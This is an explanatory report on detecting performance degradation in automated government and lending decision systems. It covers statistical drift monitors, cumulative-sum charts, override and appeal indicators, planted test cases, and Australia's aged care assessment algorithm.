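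Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of loans in a credit dataset. The readings of the four monitors did not change in any of the ten years tested, and could not have, because the monitors never received the outcomes. The experiment therefore confirms that the code works as intended, but it is the argument about the new law that establishes the limit.

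A new law often also changes who applies, because newly eligible people hear about it. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free detectors rely on the two kinds of change often happening together. An agency can't count on that. When Australia gave officials discretion over cancelling payments, job seekers had no particular reason to start missing different appointments. A change in the law is public, though, so someone can look for it without statistics.

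### Comparing applications over time

The simplest label-free method compares recent applications with those from a reference period. Many lenders use the *population stability index*. An analyst divides a feature such as income into bands and finds each band's share of cases in the reference period, *a*, and its share now, *b*. The index is the sum over all bands of

(*b* − *a*) × ln(*b*/*a*)

The population stability index is zero if the distribution has not changed, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift. If the share of refusals that go to claimants with varying earnings rises from an eighth to a half, the index is 0.73, well above that threshold. But it would also be 0.73 if the share of people applying by telephone rose from an eighth to a half, which might not cause any errors.

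Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on 1.37 million loans made through Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans scored all the later ones, and four monitors compared each year with 2008, using a threshold of 0.25 for the stability indexes. The index for the borrowers' features was above 0.5 in every later year. All four monitors stayed in alarm from 2012 onwards, even though Solozobov had not yet altered the data.

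Solozobov then added random noise to borrowers' incomes and debts, which raised the index by up to 1.84. This shows the index is sensitive, but the rise was measured against an unaltered copy of the same year's loans. A real agency has no such copy, so it would have to notice the change in a monitor that was already signaling an alarm.

The thresholds are conventions, with no guaranteed false-alarm rate. Formal two-sample tests do control that rate, but only for the claim that nothing at all has changed, which is nearly always false in a large dataset. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

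Comparing inputs is still worth doing because it takes little effort and can direct reviewers to groups that are growing. But it is a poor basis for judging whether a system has become less safe, especially for concluding that it hasn't.

### Why checking every week causes false alarms

Suppose the agency tests a fresh sample every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Staff who have looked into several false alarms may reasonably start to ignore all alarms.

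Testing all the data so far at each check, instead of a fresh sample, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of yes-or-no results with a true average of 60% and calculated a standard lower bound on that average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. The usual fix is to divide the 10% among all the checks. This limits false alarms but makes the test less sensitive than it needs to be, because successive checks share most of their data.

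They use a *confidence sequence* instead, a series of bounds wide enough that all of them hold at once with a chosen probability. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Before launch, measure the error rate on labelled cases and calculate an upper bound on it.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since launch, using a confidence sequence.
3. Give an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

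If the average error rate never exceeds its pre-launch level by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever giving an alarm is at most the sum of the two error probabilities chosen for the bounds. That limit holds whether the agency checks every week or after every case. It applies to any type of shift, but requires the labelled cases to be independent of one another.

In the main experiment on real data, a model trained on clean pictures of handwritten digits received pictures distorted in various ways. The procedure allowed for a 10% rise in errors and ran 50 times for each distortion. Only one distortion, which shifted the digits within the picture, consistently raised errors beyond that tolerance. To a human eye, it is arguably the least damaging of the distortions, so someone judging harm by how different the pictures looked would probably have picked another one.

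The procedure is late to detect slow drift because it tracks the average error rate since launch. In the example agency's thirteenth quarter, the current error rate would be 8%, but the average since launch would only just have reached the 5% limit. Even with perfect data, a test of whether that average exceeded the limit could not correctly raise an alarm before then.

### Estimating errors from confidence

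If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 decisions, and its confidence is accurate, about 10 of them are wrong. An agency could therefore estimate its error rate without any labels after launch by averaging the model's implied chance of error across its decisions. But confidence is often least reliable on unfamiliar cases, which drift makes more common.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use error estimates that only have to be good enough to tell the worst cases from the rest. They train a second model, on labelled cases from before launch, to predict how large the first model's error will be on each case. They then choose a cut-off so that the second model flags as many high-error cases as possible, with at most 20% of its flags wrong. After launch, they track the share of cases it flags, using a confidence sequence. In their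 tests, the second model's predictions explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but it caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of all cases the second model flags by mistake does not rise, on average, above its level before launch. Nobody can check this without labels. Suppose the second model has learned to flag claimants with varying earnings, and the agency then fixes the way its software handles them. If more of these claimants apply, flags increase but errors don't, and the agency gets a false alarm. If the law changes, the agency gets no warning of new errors, because the second model learned from errors under the old law and its flags don't change.

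The largest experiment used US census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. The low share of false alarms would appeal to a benefits office, but the method missed about half of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm would offer little reassurance. A rule engine also has no confidence score, so the agency would have to train the second model on several thousand re-decided cases.

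### Disagreement among models

Several models can fit the same past cases equally well and still disagree about unfamiliar ones. If they start to disagree more than usual, the new cases probably differ from the old ones in a way that affects decisions. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a three-stage test based on this idea.

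- **Train.** The model's last layer gives a range of plausible answers for each case instead of one. Drawing from that range produces many slightly different versions of the model, and their average makes the actual decisions.
- **Calibrate.** The monitor draws many batches from familiar cases that the model did not train on. For each batch, it finds the version that disagrees most often with the average, and stores that rate of disagreement.
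- **Deploy.** The monitor does the same for each new batch, and gives an alarm if the highest disagreement is in, say, the top 10% of the stored rates.

The monitor can be calibrated without labels. After launch, it runs without labels or the training data, which helps if that data is confidential. If the cases have not changed, one batch in ten gives a false alarm, so an agency that checked a separate batch every month would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

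Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M's false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen rate when a shift is harmless, but the proof covers an idealised version that searches all suitable models. They also assume that the right answers have not changed, so D3M is still subject to the limit on label-free tests. If the original model is poor, its versions may already disagree so much on familiar cases that extra disagreement doesn't stand out. The detection rate can then be no better than the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive.

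They compared D3M with seven other methods on three datasets where the model was known to get worse. *Detectron*, an earlier disagreement method, was usually the closest rival, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during monitoring. These are the shares of harmful shifts that each detected, using batches of 10 or 50 cases:

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
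|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Detecting anything from ten unlabelled cases is impressive, but the results were unstable on the heart disease dataset, the one most like a benefits claim. With 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. With 20 cases, the average detection rate was 25%, lower than with 10.

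The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods after that. The model barely got worse, and D3M gave few false alarms. When they trained the model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients from other age groups, its performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change.

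### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Even a few labels help a lot, because they can reveal that the right answer has changed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of labels with easily obtained predictions for all the other cases.

Suppose reviewers at the example agency re-decide 100 of a quarter's 2,500 refusals, and a language model gives its own opinion on all 2,500. It calls 6% of the 2,400 unreviewed refusals wrongful. Among the 100 reviewed ones, it calls 7 wrongful, but the reviewers find only 3. The language model has overstated the rate by 4 percentage points, so the estimate is

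6% + (3% − 7%) = 2%

The 100 re-decisions alone would have given 3%. The combined figure is usually closer to the truth if the language model tends to flag the same cases as the reviewers, because much of the chance error from sampling those 100 cases then cancels out. If its predictions are unrelated to the reviewers' decisions, combining the two only adds noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight the predictions, recalculating the weight from past data so that it shrinks when the predictions are unhelpful.

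The monitor feeds these estimates into the procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how bad the predictions are, as long as the labelled cases in every period are drawn at random from the same stream as the unlabelled ones. An agency that re-decided only appealed refusals would lose the guarantee.

In the first experiment, a model classified pictures that gradually became noisier. The monitor received one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. Errors passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800, while a label-free method raised none during the experiment. In the second experiment, a language model answered questions that became harder, and errors passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the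 labels-only method at about step 530.

The delay was therefore a fifth shorter for the pictures and an eighth shorter for the questions. These gains are modest, and the default false-alarm probability was 25%, which is high for a system whose alarms might stop payments. The alarm came sooner when the predictions were better, at about step 450 with the strongest of five language models and about step 509 with the weakest. An agency that already uses a language model to read its files could save reviewers some time this way, but it would still need them.

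### A cumulative-sum chart for the example agency

An agency that regularly re-decides refusals can chart the results directly. A *cumulative-sum chart* adds up evidence for a higher error rate and discards old evidence against it, so a long good period doesn't hide a recent rise in errors.

The agency chooses two rates to tell apart, here its launch rate of 2% and its limit of 5%. A wrongful refusal is 2.5 times as likely at 5% as at 2%, so each one is worth ln(0.05/0.02), or about 0.92 points. A correct refusal is slightly less likely at 5%, so each one is worth ln(0.95/0.98), or about −0.031 points. At the end of each quarter, the agency adds the points from its 100 re-decisions to a running total. If the total is below zero, the agency resets it to zero.

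A quarter with 2 wrongful refusals moves the total down by 1.2, and one with 5 moves it up by 1.6. The total tends to rise once the true rate is above about 3.3%. Suppose the agency gives an alarm when the total reaches 3. With the usual drift, and assuming that reviewers make no mistakes, the chart would behave like this:

| Quarter | Wrongful share of refusals | Average movement of the total before any reset | Chance of an alarm by the end of the quarter |
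|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | −1.2 | Under 1% |
| 2 | 2.5% | −0.7 | 3% |
| 3 | 3.0% | −0.3 | 8% |
| 4 | 3.5% | +0.2 | 19% |
| 5 | 4.0% | +0.7 | 36% |
| 6 | 4.5% | +1.2 | 56% |
| 7 | 5.0% | +1.6 | 75% |

The chart is more likely than not to give an alarm by the end of the sixth quarter, when the system reaches its limit, but there is a 44% chance that the agency passes the limit without one. The chart is still far better than the incident record, which is probably empty at that point, but an alarm that late leaves no time to fix the system first.

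Two changes would bring the alarm forward. The agency could lower the threshold, which causes more false alarms, or re-decide more refusals, which costs more:

| Refusals re-decided each quarter | Threshold | Chance of an alarm by the end of quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | Quarter 6 | Average time to a false alarm if the rate stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 19% | 36% | 56% | 28 years |
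| 100 | 2 | 35% | 55% | 74% | 10 years |
| 400 | 3 | 38% | 70% | About 90% | Nearly 70 years |

With 100 re-decisions, the agency should use the lower threshold, because a false alarm every ten years is a minor drawback. Re-deciding 400 refusals a quarter is better on every measure except cost. It will probably raise an alarm by the end of the fifth quarter, while the agency still has half a percentage point of its error margin left.

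A cumulative-sum chart will eventually give a false alarm, but the agency chooses how long that takes on average, whereas a confidence sequence limits the chance of ever giving one. Controlling the average time to a false alarm is usually more useful for a system that should run for years and may start to drift at any time.

The chart depends on consistent reviewers. The slightly inaccurate reviewers in the previous section would report 3.8% when the true rate was 2%, so the chart would tend to climb from the first quarter even though nothing had changed. The agency can avoid this by setting the chart's lower rate to what the same reviewers reported at launch, and its upper rate to what they would report if the true rate were at the limit. If the reviewers apply an outdated law, however, the chart will miss the change in the law, just as a label-free test would.

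### The case for making such tests standard

Dolin and colleagues argue that developers of predictive AI in health care should use tests like these routinely. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Where monitoring exists, they say, it is often manual and sporadic, and clinicians may notice a decline only after it has done significant harm.

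Some researchers want every method of monitoring clinical models to have its error rates and assumptions stated in advance. They would test separately for changes in the data and for worse performance, and then look for the patients most affected. They object to replacing monitoring with a model that learns continuously from new cases, because such a model needs frequent labels, can lose accuracy unnoticed, and leaves no fixed version for a regulator to examine. The lack of a fixed version would also be a problem for a benefits office, which may have to explain to a tribunal how its software decided a claim two years earlier.

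The position paper includes no experiments. Its claim that hypothesis tests need few labels is somewhat overstated, because only its tests for changes in the inputs work without labels, and it lists the shortage of labels as an unsolved problem for the other tests.

The proposed tests assume that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise. Small samples seldom do, so a developer who collects fewer labels gets fewer alarms. A regulator could instead require evidence that the error rate is below the limit. But to show this with 95% confidence from 100 re-decisions a quarter, the example agency could have at most one wrongful refusal in each sample. It would fail about 60% of the time even if its error rate were still 2%, as at launch. The stricter rule becomes practical with 400 re-decisions, so it makes sense to set a minimum sample size before choosing the test.

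### Late labels, small groups and changed outcomes

Late labels delay every alarm that depends on them. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for loans. If the example agency's re-decisions took two quarters, an alarm due at the end of the sixth quarter would arrive at the end of the eighth, when the error rate was already 6%.

Partial results can help before the final outcome is known. Sanderink's model ranked shares by their expected performance over the next 20 trading days. A monitor that used partial results raised alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than one based on a slow-moving average of past performance. The test covered a single group of at most 100 US companies, so the size of the gain may not carry over. A benefits office might similarly use an employer's confirmation of wages without waiting for the whole file.

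Changes within small groups are harder to detect. Of the example agency's 100 re-decisions, only 12 or 13 concern claimants with varying earnings. If the wrongful share in that group doubled from 9% to 18%, the overall share would rise only to 3.1%, which is too low to make the chart tend to climb. Giving each group its own chart increases the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent charts that each gave one every 28 years would together give one about every 17 months. It works better to sample more cases from the groups most at risk and chart each of those groups separately.

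The system can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die within 14 days, and the staff respond and save the patient. The records then show a wrong prediction, so the model looks worse when staff respond well. A fraud score can have the opposite problem. If a genuine claimant gives up after receiving an investigation letter, the agency may count the withdrawal as a fraud prevented, which makes the model look better than it is. Dolin and colleagues recommend tracking how a tool affects treatment and patients' outcomes, but leave the analysis of causes to future work.

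Re-decisions avoid most of this problem, because reviewers judge whether a refusal was right on the facts and the law at the time, whatever the claimant did next. To test a fraud score, the agency could also pay a random sample of flagged claims without telling the claimants about the flag, then check those claims thoroughly. It would lose some money to fraud but learn how often the flags were wrong. A hospital can't withhold treatment from a random sample of patients for the same purpose.

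## Early signs from overrides, appeals and planted test cases

Even with regular re-decisions, the example agency may pass its limit before its chart gives an alarm. Ordinary work produces signs that often arrive sooner, such as staff overruling the software, refused people appealing, and colleagues catching mistakes before a letter goes out. Records of these events take little effort to collect, but each kind can appear to improve while the system gets worse.

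A *leading indicator* is a measurement expected to worsen before harm becomes visible. To trust one, an agency needs to be able to explain, step by step, how the measurement is linked to the harm, and needs evidence that the measurement worsens before the harm appears. The measurement should also be hard to improve without improving the system, because managers held accountable for a number tend to find the easiest way to improve it.

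Collecting more metrics does not remove the need for these conditions. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia in 2003. None of them helped to predict the loss, according to Leveson (2015) in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*.

### Deriving indicators from assumptions

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposes starting from the assumptions a system's safety depends on, which designers make about the equipment, the staff and the surroundings. She defines a leading indicator as a warning that one of these assumptions has failed or is weakening. Each indicator should be traceable to an assumption and have an action attached to it.

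One of Leveson's examples is the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, which released a deadly gas in 1984. The plant was supposed to keep the chemical cold, but managers turned off the refrigeration, most likely to save money, and staff raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. The assumption that the chemical would stay cold no longer held, and the alarm no longer alerted staff when it warmed past the original limit.

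The example agency's safety rests on assumptions too. Three of them lead to indicators that it could start using at launch:

| Assumption | Indicator | Route to harm | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of refusals go to claimants with varying earnings | That group's share of refusals each month | The software is wrong far more often about this group | Narrow the definition of "varying earnings" |
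| Reviewers catch half of the software's wrongful refusals | Share of planted errors that they catch | Every error they miss goes out in a letter | Plant only obvious errors |
| People can get a wrong refusal reversed before they lose their home | Age of the appeals still waiting | Each month in the queue is a month without money | Return appeals as "incomplete" to restart the clock |

The first indicator, the share of refusals that go to people with varying earnings, has the clearest link to wrongful refusals. If that share rises from an eighth to a quarter, the wrongful share of all refusals rises from 2% to 3%. The two shares rise together, so the indicator gives early warning only because the agency can count the group's refusals on the day it issues them, while re-decisions take weeks or months.

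Evidence that an indicator moves before re-decision results do is harder to get. The example agency could compare the indicator's past readings with later re-decision results, but it reaches its limit after six quarters, so it would have at most six pairs of numbers. It therefore has to rely mostly on a causal argument that the indicator should move first. This reliance is also the main weakness of Leveson's method, which Leveson proposed as a hypothesis.

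Leveson would list any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely that is, because such estimates have a poor record. Boeing's 787 was expected to have one battery problem in 10 million flight hours, but had two in the first 52,000. This approach makes the list very long, since almost any assumption about a benefits office could fail. The agency could shorten it by considering how much each failure would change the error rate, which it can often calculate, as with the varying-earnings group.

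The method also covers foreseeable changes, which Leveson calls *signposts*, each with a response planned in advance. If Australia's employment department had treated any amendment to the penalty rules as a signpost that required checking its software against the new text, it would not have needed anyone to suspect a problem in April 2022.

### What a falling override rate means

An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's output. Suppose again that the example agency's software proposes 400 wrongful refusals a year, and reviewers catch half of them and never overrule a correct one. The agency records 200 overrides. Here are two ways in which that number could halve:

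| | Wrongful refusals proposed | Overrides | Wrongful refusals sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Better software, same reviewers | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Same software, less careful reviewers | 400 | 100 | 300 |

A manager who sees only the middle column cannot tell whether the agency's wrongful refusals have halved or risen by half. Similarly, Kasneci and Kasneci note that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be a formality. They suggest tracking how long reviewers spend, what share of planted errors they catch, and how often they override or escalate.

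Review time is the easiest of these signs to collect. If the average check falls from twenty minutes to two, reviewers can't be reading the same documents as before. A fall in review time is a reason to look at the reviewers' work, although a better screen layout can also save time without any loss of care. Steady review time is weak evidence that reviewers are still checking carefully, because a reviewer can leave a file open during lunch.

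Reviewers' reasons are more informative if they write them in their own words. Someone who writes that the March payslip covers five weeks has evidently read the payslip. A reason chosen from a list shows much less, as with New Zealand's food grant codes. But a reviewer who approves a refusal without reading it can still paste in a plausible sentence, perhaps with a language model's help, so reasons need occasional checking against the file.

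### Planted errors

Planting test cases that the agency knows are wrong directly measures the share of errors reviewers catch, while overrides and appeals give only indirect evidence of it. Suppose the agency adds 100 wrongful refusals to the reviewers' queue over a year. If reviewers still catch half of all errors, they will very probably catch between 40 and 60 of these. If they now catch only a quarter, the corresponding range is 17 to 34. The ranges don't overlap, so the agency can tell which row of the table it is in.

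The agency can also use the planted cases to estimate how many real errors got past the reviewers. If reviewers catch a share *c* of errors and made *V* correct overrides on real cases, the software proposed about *V*/*c* wrongful refusals, of which about *V*(1 − *c*)/*c* were issued. With 100 correct overrides, about 100 wrongful refusals were issued if *c* is a half, and 300 if it is a quarter. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, *c* will be too high and the agency will underestimate how many errors got through.

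The model for planted test cases is *threat image projection* in airport security. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual, then sees a message that the item was fake. This gives airports a running measure of how often screeners detect threats, and gives screeners feedback on dangerous items they would otherwise almost never see.

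People miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Later work by the same group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses. Planting errors may therefore make reviewers more careful as well as measure how careful they are. Logs of fictional threats can also show when attention fails. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) studied such logs from an Australian airport and found that detection declined over a shift when traffic was heavy.

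A good score on projected images doesn't show that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A projected image tests only whether someone reads the screen correctly, while an undercover tester also tests the body scanner, the search and the rest of the checkpoint. Similarly, a planted refusal in the reviewers' queue tests the reviewers, but not whether a claimant would understand the letter or get through to the appeals office.

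Planting test cases also has ethical limits. A fictional knife delays a passenger by a few seconds, but a planted claim takes up twenty minutes that a reviewer could have spent on a real one. At 100 planted cases a year, that adds up to about 33 hours of work, which seems reasonable. The agency should build the cases from old files with the identifying details changed, and make sure no planted case can trigger a real letter or payment. It should also tell reviewers that it plants cases, but not which ones.

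The agency should avoid scoring individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches half of all errors will catch three or fewer of ten planted ones about 17% of the time, so a manager who acted on the scores would regularly reprimand careful people for bad luck. Reviewers who fear reprimands can also protect themselves by overruling everything, which the agency can detect only by checking how often they overrule correct refusals.

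### How child welfare workers used a risk score

Researchers seldom get to watch officials deciding whether to follow a machine's advice. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and chose which to investigate. Some randomly chosen teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams were supposed to look at the score only after their first discussion.

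The researchers found no significant association between the tool's scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. Caseworkers dismissed scores in the middle of the range, and one called them "useless". When a score conflicted with their own view, they usually said the tool was wrong because it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors, or because it lacked context.

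Some of those explanations can't have been right. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history was a single drunk-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. An agency that looks for software faults in override reasons will partly find its staff's guesses about how the software works.

Agreement with the tool was even less informative. Eiermann and colleagues never saw caseworkers question a score that matched their own view, so if the tool and the team made the same mistake, nothing in the meeting would have revealed it. Counting agreements as confirmations would falsely reassure the agency, especially if staff and software rely on the same incomplete records.

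The study covers only Douglas County, soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where scores did change decisions. When supervisors saw the score, they arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The results may differ partly because Douglas County's teams formed a view before they saw the score.

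When a team records its view before seeing the score and its final decision afterwards, reviewers can check how often it changed its mind. This helps with monitoring whether or not it affects decisions. If staff see the score first, nobody can tell whether they agreed with it or deferred to it. Counting overrides also requires a stated cut-off. Without one, a decision to investigate a family that scored 12 out of 20 can't be classed as following the tool or overriding it.

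### Appeals

Each successful appeal identifies a decision that somebody with authority has found to be wrong. But the share of appeals that succeed is not the error rate, as the section on measuring errors explained, and the two can differ widely when few people appeal. Suppose, for this case only, that appealing to the example agency is so difficult that only 50 of the 10,000 people it refuses each year appeal. Of these, 20 come from the 200 people who were wrongly refused and 30 from the 9,800 who were correctly refused. If the appeals body decides every case correctly, it overturns 20 of the 50 refusals, or 40%, which is twenty times the true error rate of 2%.

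The 20 successful appeals prove that at least 0.2% of all refusals were wrongful, but they do not establish how many of the 9,950 uncontested refusals were also wrongful.

Changes over time are more useful, but only if the agency knows what else has changed. This table returns to the usual assumption that 1,200 people appeal each year at launch:

| What has changed since launch | Wrongful share of refusals | Appeals | Overturned | Share overturned |
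|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 1,200 | 40 | 3.3% |
| The software makes more errors | 5% | About 1,220 | 100 | 8.2% |
| Free legal advice doubles appeals by wrongly refused people | 2% | 1,240 | 80 | 6.5% |
| Errors double, but a confusing new letter halves appeals by wrongly refused people | 4% | About 1,180 | 40 | 3.4% |

In the third case, the alarming numbers reflect an improvement, because more people are getting wrong decisions reversed. The last case is the dangerous one, because the number of errors has doubled but neither the number nor the share of successful appeals has changed enough for anyone to notice.

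The agency should therefore log every change to its letters, deadlines and advice services next to the appeal figures. If the share overturned rises sharply when none of these has changed, more errors are a likely cause. The total number of appeals is a poor guide by itself, because it increases by only 2% when the wrongful share reaches the limit in the second case.

The reasons appeals succeed can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the rates. If 25 of the 40 overturned refusals were overturned because of the same rule about holiday pay, the agency has probably found a defect, and it can search its other refusals for the same pattern. It should separate these cases from appeals that succeeded because the claimant brought new evidence, which may point to a poor application form instead. Either way, the sign comes late, because the claimant has already gone without money while waiting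 for a hearing.

### Near misses

Near misses come earlier, before anyone has been harmed. The best-known scheme for collecting them is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report unsafe situations, such as a misheard instruction or a confusing chart, and describe what they think contributed. NASA removes the names. The regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish people, and someone who broke a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty by reporting within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

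The scheme is good at showing how things go wrong, but reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't show how often they do. Suppose the example agency's reviewers catch 200 wrongful refusals a year and report one in ten as near misses, which gives 20 reports. The agency then fixes some of the software's faults and makes reporting quick and confidential. The next year, the reviewers catch 100 and report four in ten, so the number of reports doubles to 40 even though the software makes half as many errors.

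A target for fewer near-miss reports would penalise this agency for its success, and staff could meet it by not reporting near misses. The agency can also use planted cases to estimate the total number of near misses from the number reported. If reviewers catch 50 planted errors and file near-miss reports on 20 of them, the reporting rate is about 40%. This works only if reviewers don't learn that a case was planted until after they have had the chance to report it.

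### Australia's aged care tool

An agency that forbids overrides loses any information its staff's disagreement with the system could have provided. Australia banned overrides in November 2025 in its Support at Home programme, which pays for care that helps older people stay out of residential homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year. Adjacent levels differ by A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*.

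An official called an assessment delegate signs the decision but may not change the level. Officials told a Senate hearing, covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, that the delegate confirms that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and that the answers represent the person. This check guards against wrong inputs, but not against a formula that turns correct inputs into the wrong level. The algorithm also ignores the assessor's free-text comments, which go only into the support plan.

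The officials said the government had decided on the ban in the 2024–25 budget process. Assessors apparently didn't know, and one complained that in May 2025 trainers had promised them the option to override, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026).

Papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) under freedom of information law show that, just before the restriction took effect, the department prepared to telephone assessment organisations to explain it. They could override the algorithm's result only in limited situations, such as end-of-life care or a move to a residential home. For continuing home support, they had to accept the result. The department said the new rules did not legally allow any other level.

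The override button stayed in the software, and anyone who used it still had to give a reason. But the department planned to monitor its use as part of managing the organisations' contracts, and to deal with overrides that did not follow the guidance, promising a "supportive and educational approach". Even so, an override to a higher level of home support now counted as the assessor's mistake rather than as possible evidence that the algorithm was wrong.

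### The case for consistency

The department had a serious reason for limiting discretion. Its first assistant secretary, Greg Pugh, told the senators that under the old system people with similar needs had received very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors placed about 20–25% of people at the top level nationally, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in need could explain some of that gap but probably not most of it.

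An algorithm treats identical answers identically, but it could still give everyone with a particular condition too little. Testing is needed to find out whether it does, and the tests fell short. The department collected 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial and asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run such a system for a period without direct effects on funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Senator David Pocock later criticised the department for not having independent clinicians verify the results, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

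### What the complaints and reviews revealed

Complaints followed quickly, though most are hard to assess. Adrian Morgan, who manages a home care provider in Queensland, wrote that 37% of its requests for a higher level were now rejected, compared with virtually none before November 2025. The figure is one company's own count, reported by The Weekly SOURCE (2026), and the earlier rejection rate near zero may mean that the old system was too generous. The tool's handling of motor neurone disease is stronger evidence of a fault. It repeatedly underrated the urgency of these rapidly worsening cases, and in June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for them.

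People also have 28 days to ask the department to review a decision. In March 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, offered as reassurance that there had been 800 requests from 180,000 assessments, "less than half a percent" (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive*, 2026). A low request rate doesn't show that the other 99.6% of results were correct. The interviewer pointed out that a first response could take three months, by which time some of the people affected would have died.

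Officials gave the Senate the same total of about 800 requests, and said they had finalised 181 and changed 24 decisions. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, gives later figures. The total had reached 989, and by early June the department had finalised 606:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
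| Not explained | 65 |

The first four outcomes add up to 541, so 65 finalised requests are missing from the published breakdown. The department's 132 changes amount to 22% of all finalised requests, 59% of those it either changed or upheld, and less than 0.1% of the assessments Rae mentioned. None of these percentages is the tool's error rate.

The trend is more informative. The department received 170 requests in all of 2024–25, whereas the 989 came in about seven months, so the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. Liao describes the increase as nearly sixfold, which compares the totals without adjusting for the shorter period. Publicity and the new law may explain part of the increase, but a rise this large was still a good reason to examine the algorithm.

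However, the reviews probably could not reveal a poor formula. The law requires funding levels to follow the prescribed criteria, so a reviewer can correct a wrong answer about someone's mobility but apparently can't decide that the criteria give too little weight to dementia. If so, a case that the department "upheld" shows only that it applied the rules correctly.

### Concessions and the Ombudsman's findings

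The government made concessions in stages. It set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock sponsored a bill to restore overrides. Before the vote, the government announced that humans would intervene in "outlier" cases, Aged Care Insite reported. Assessors can now escalate some complex cases, but Liao writes that the algorithm still makes the final decision on funding.

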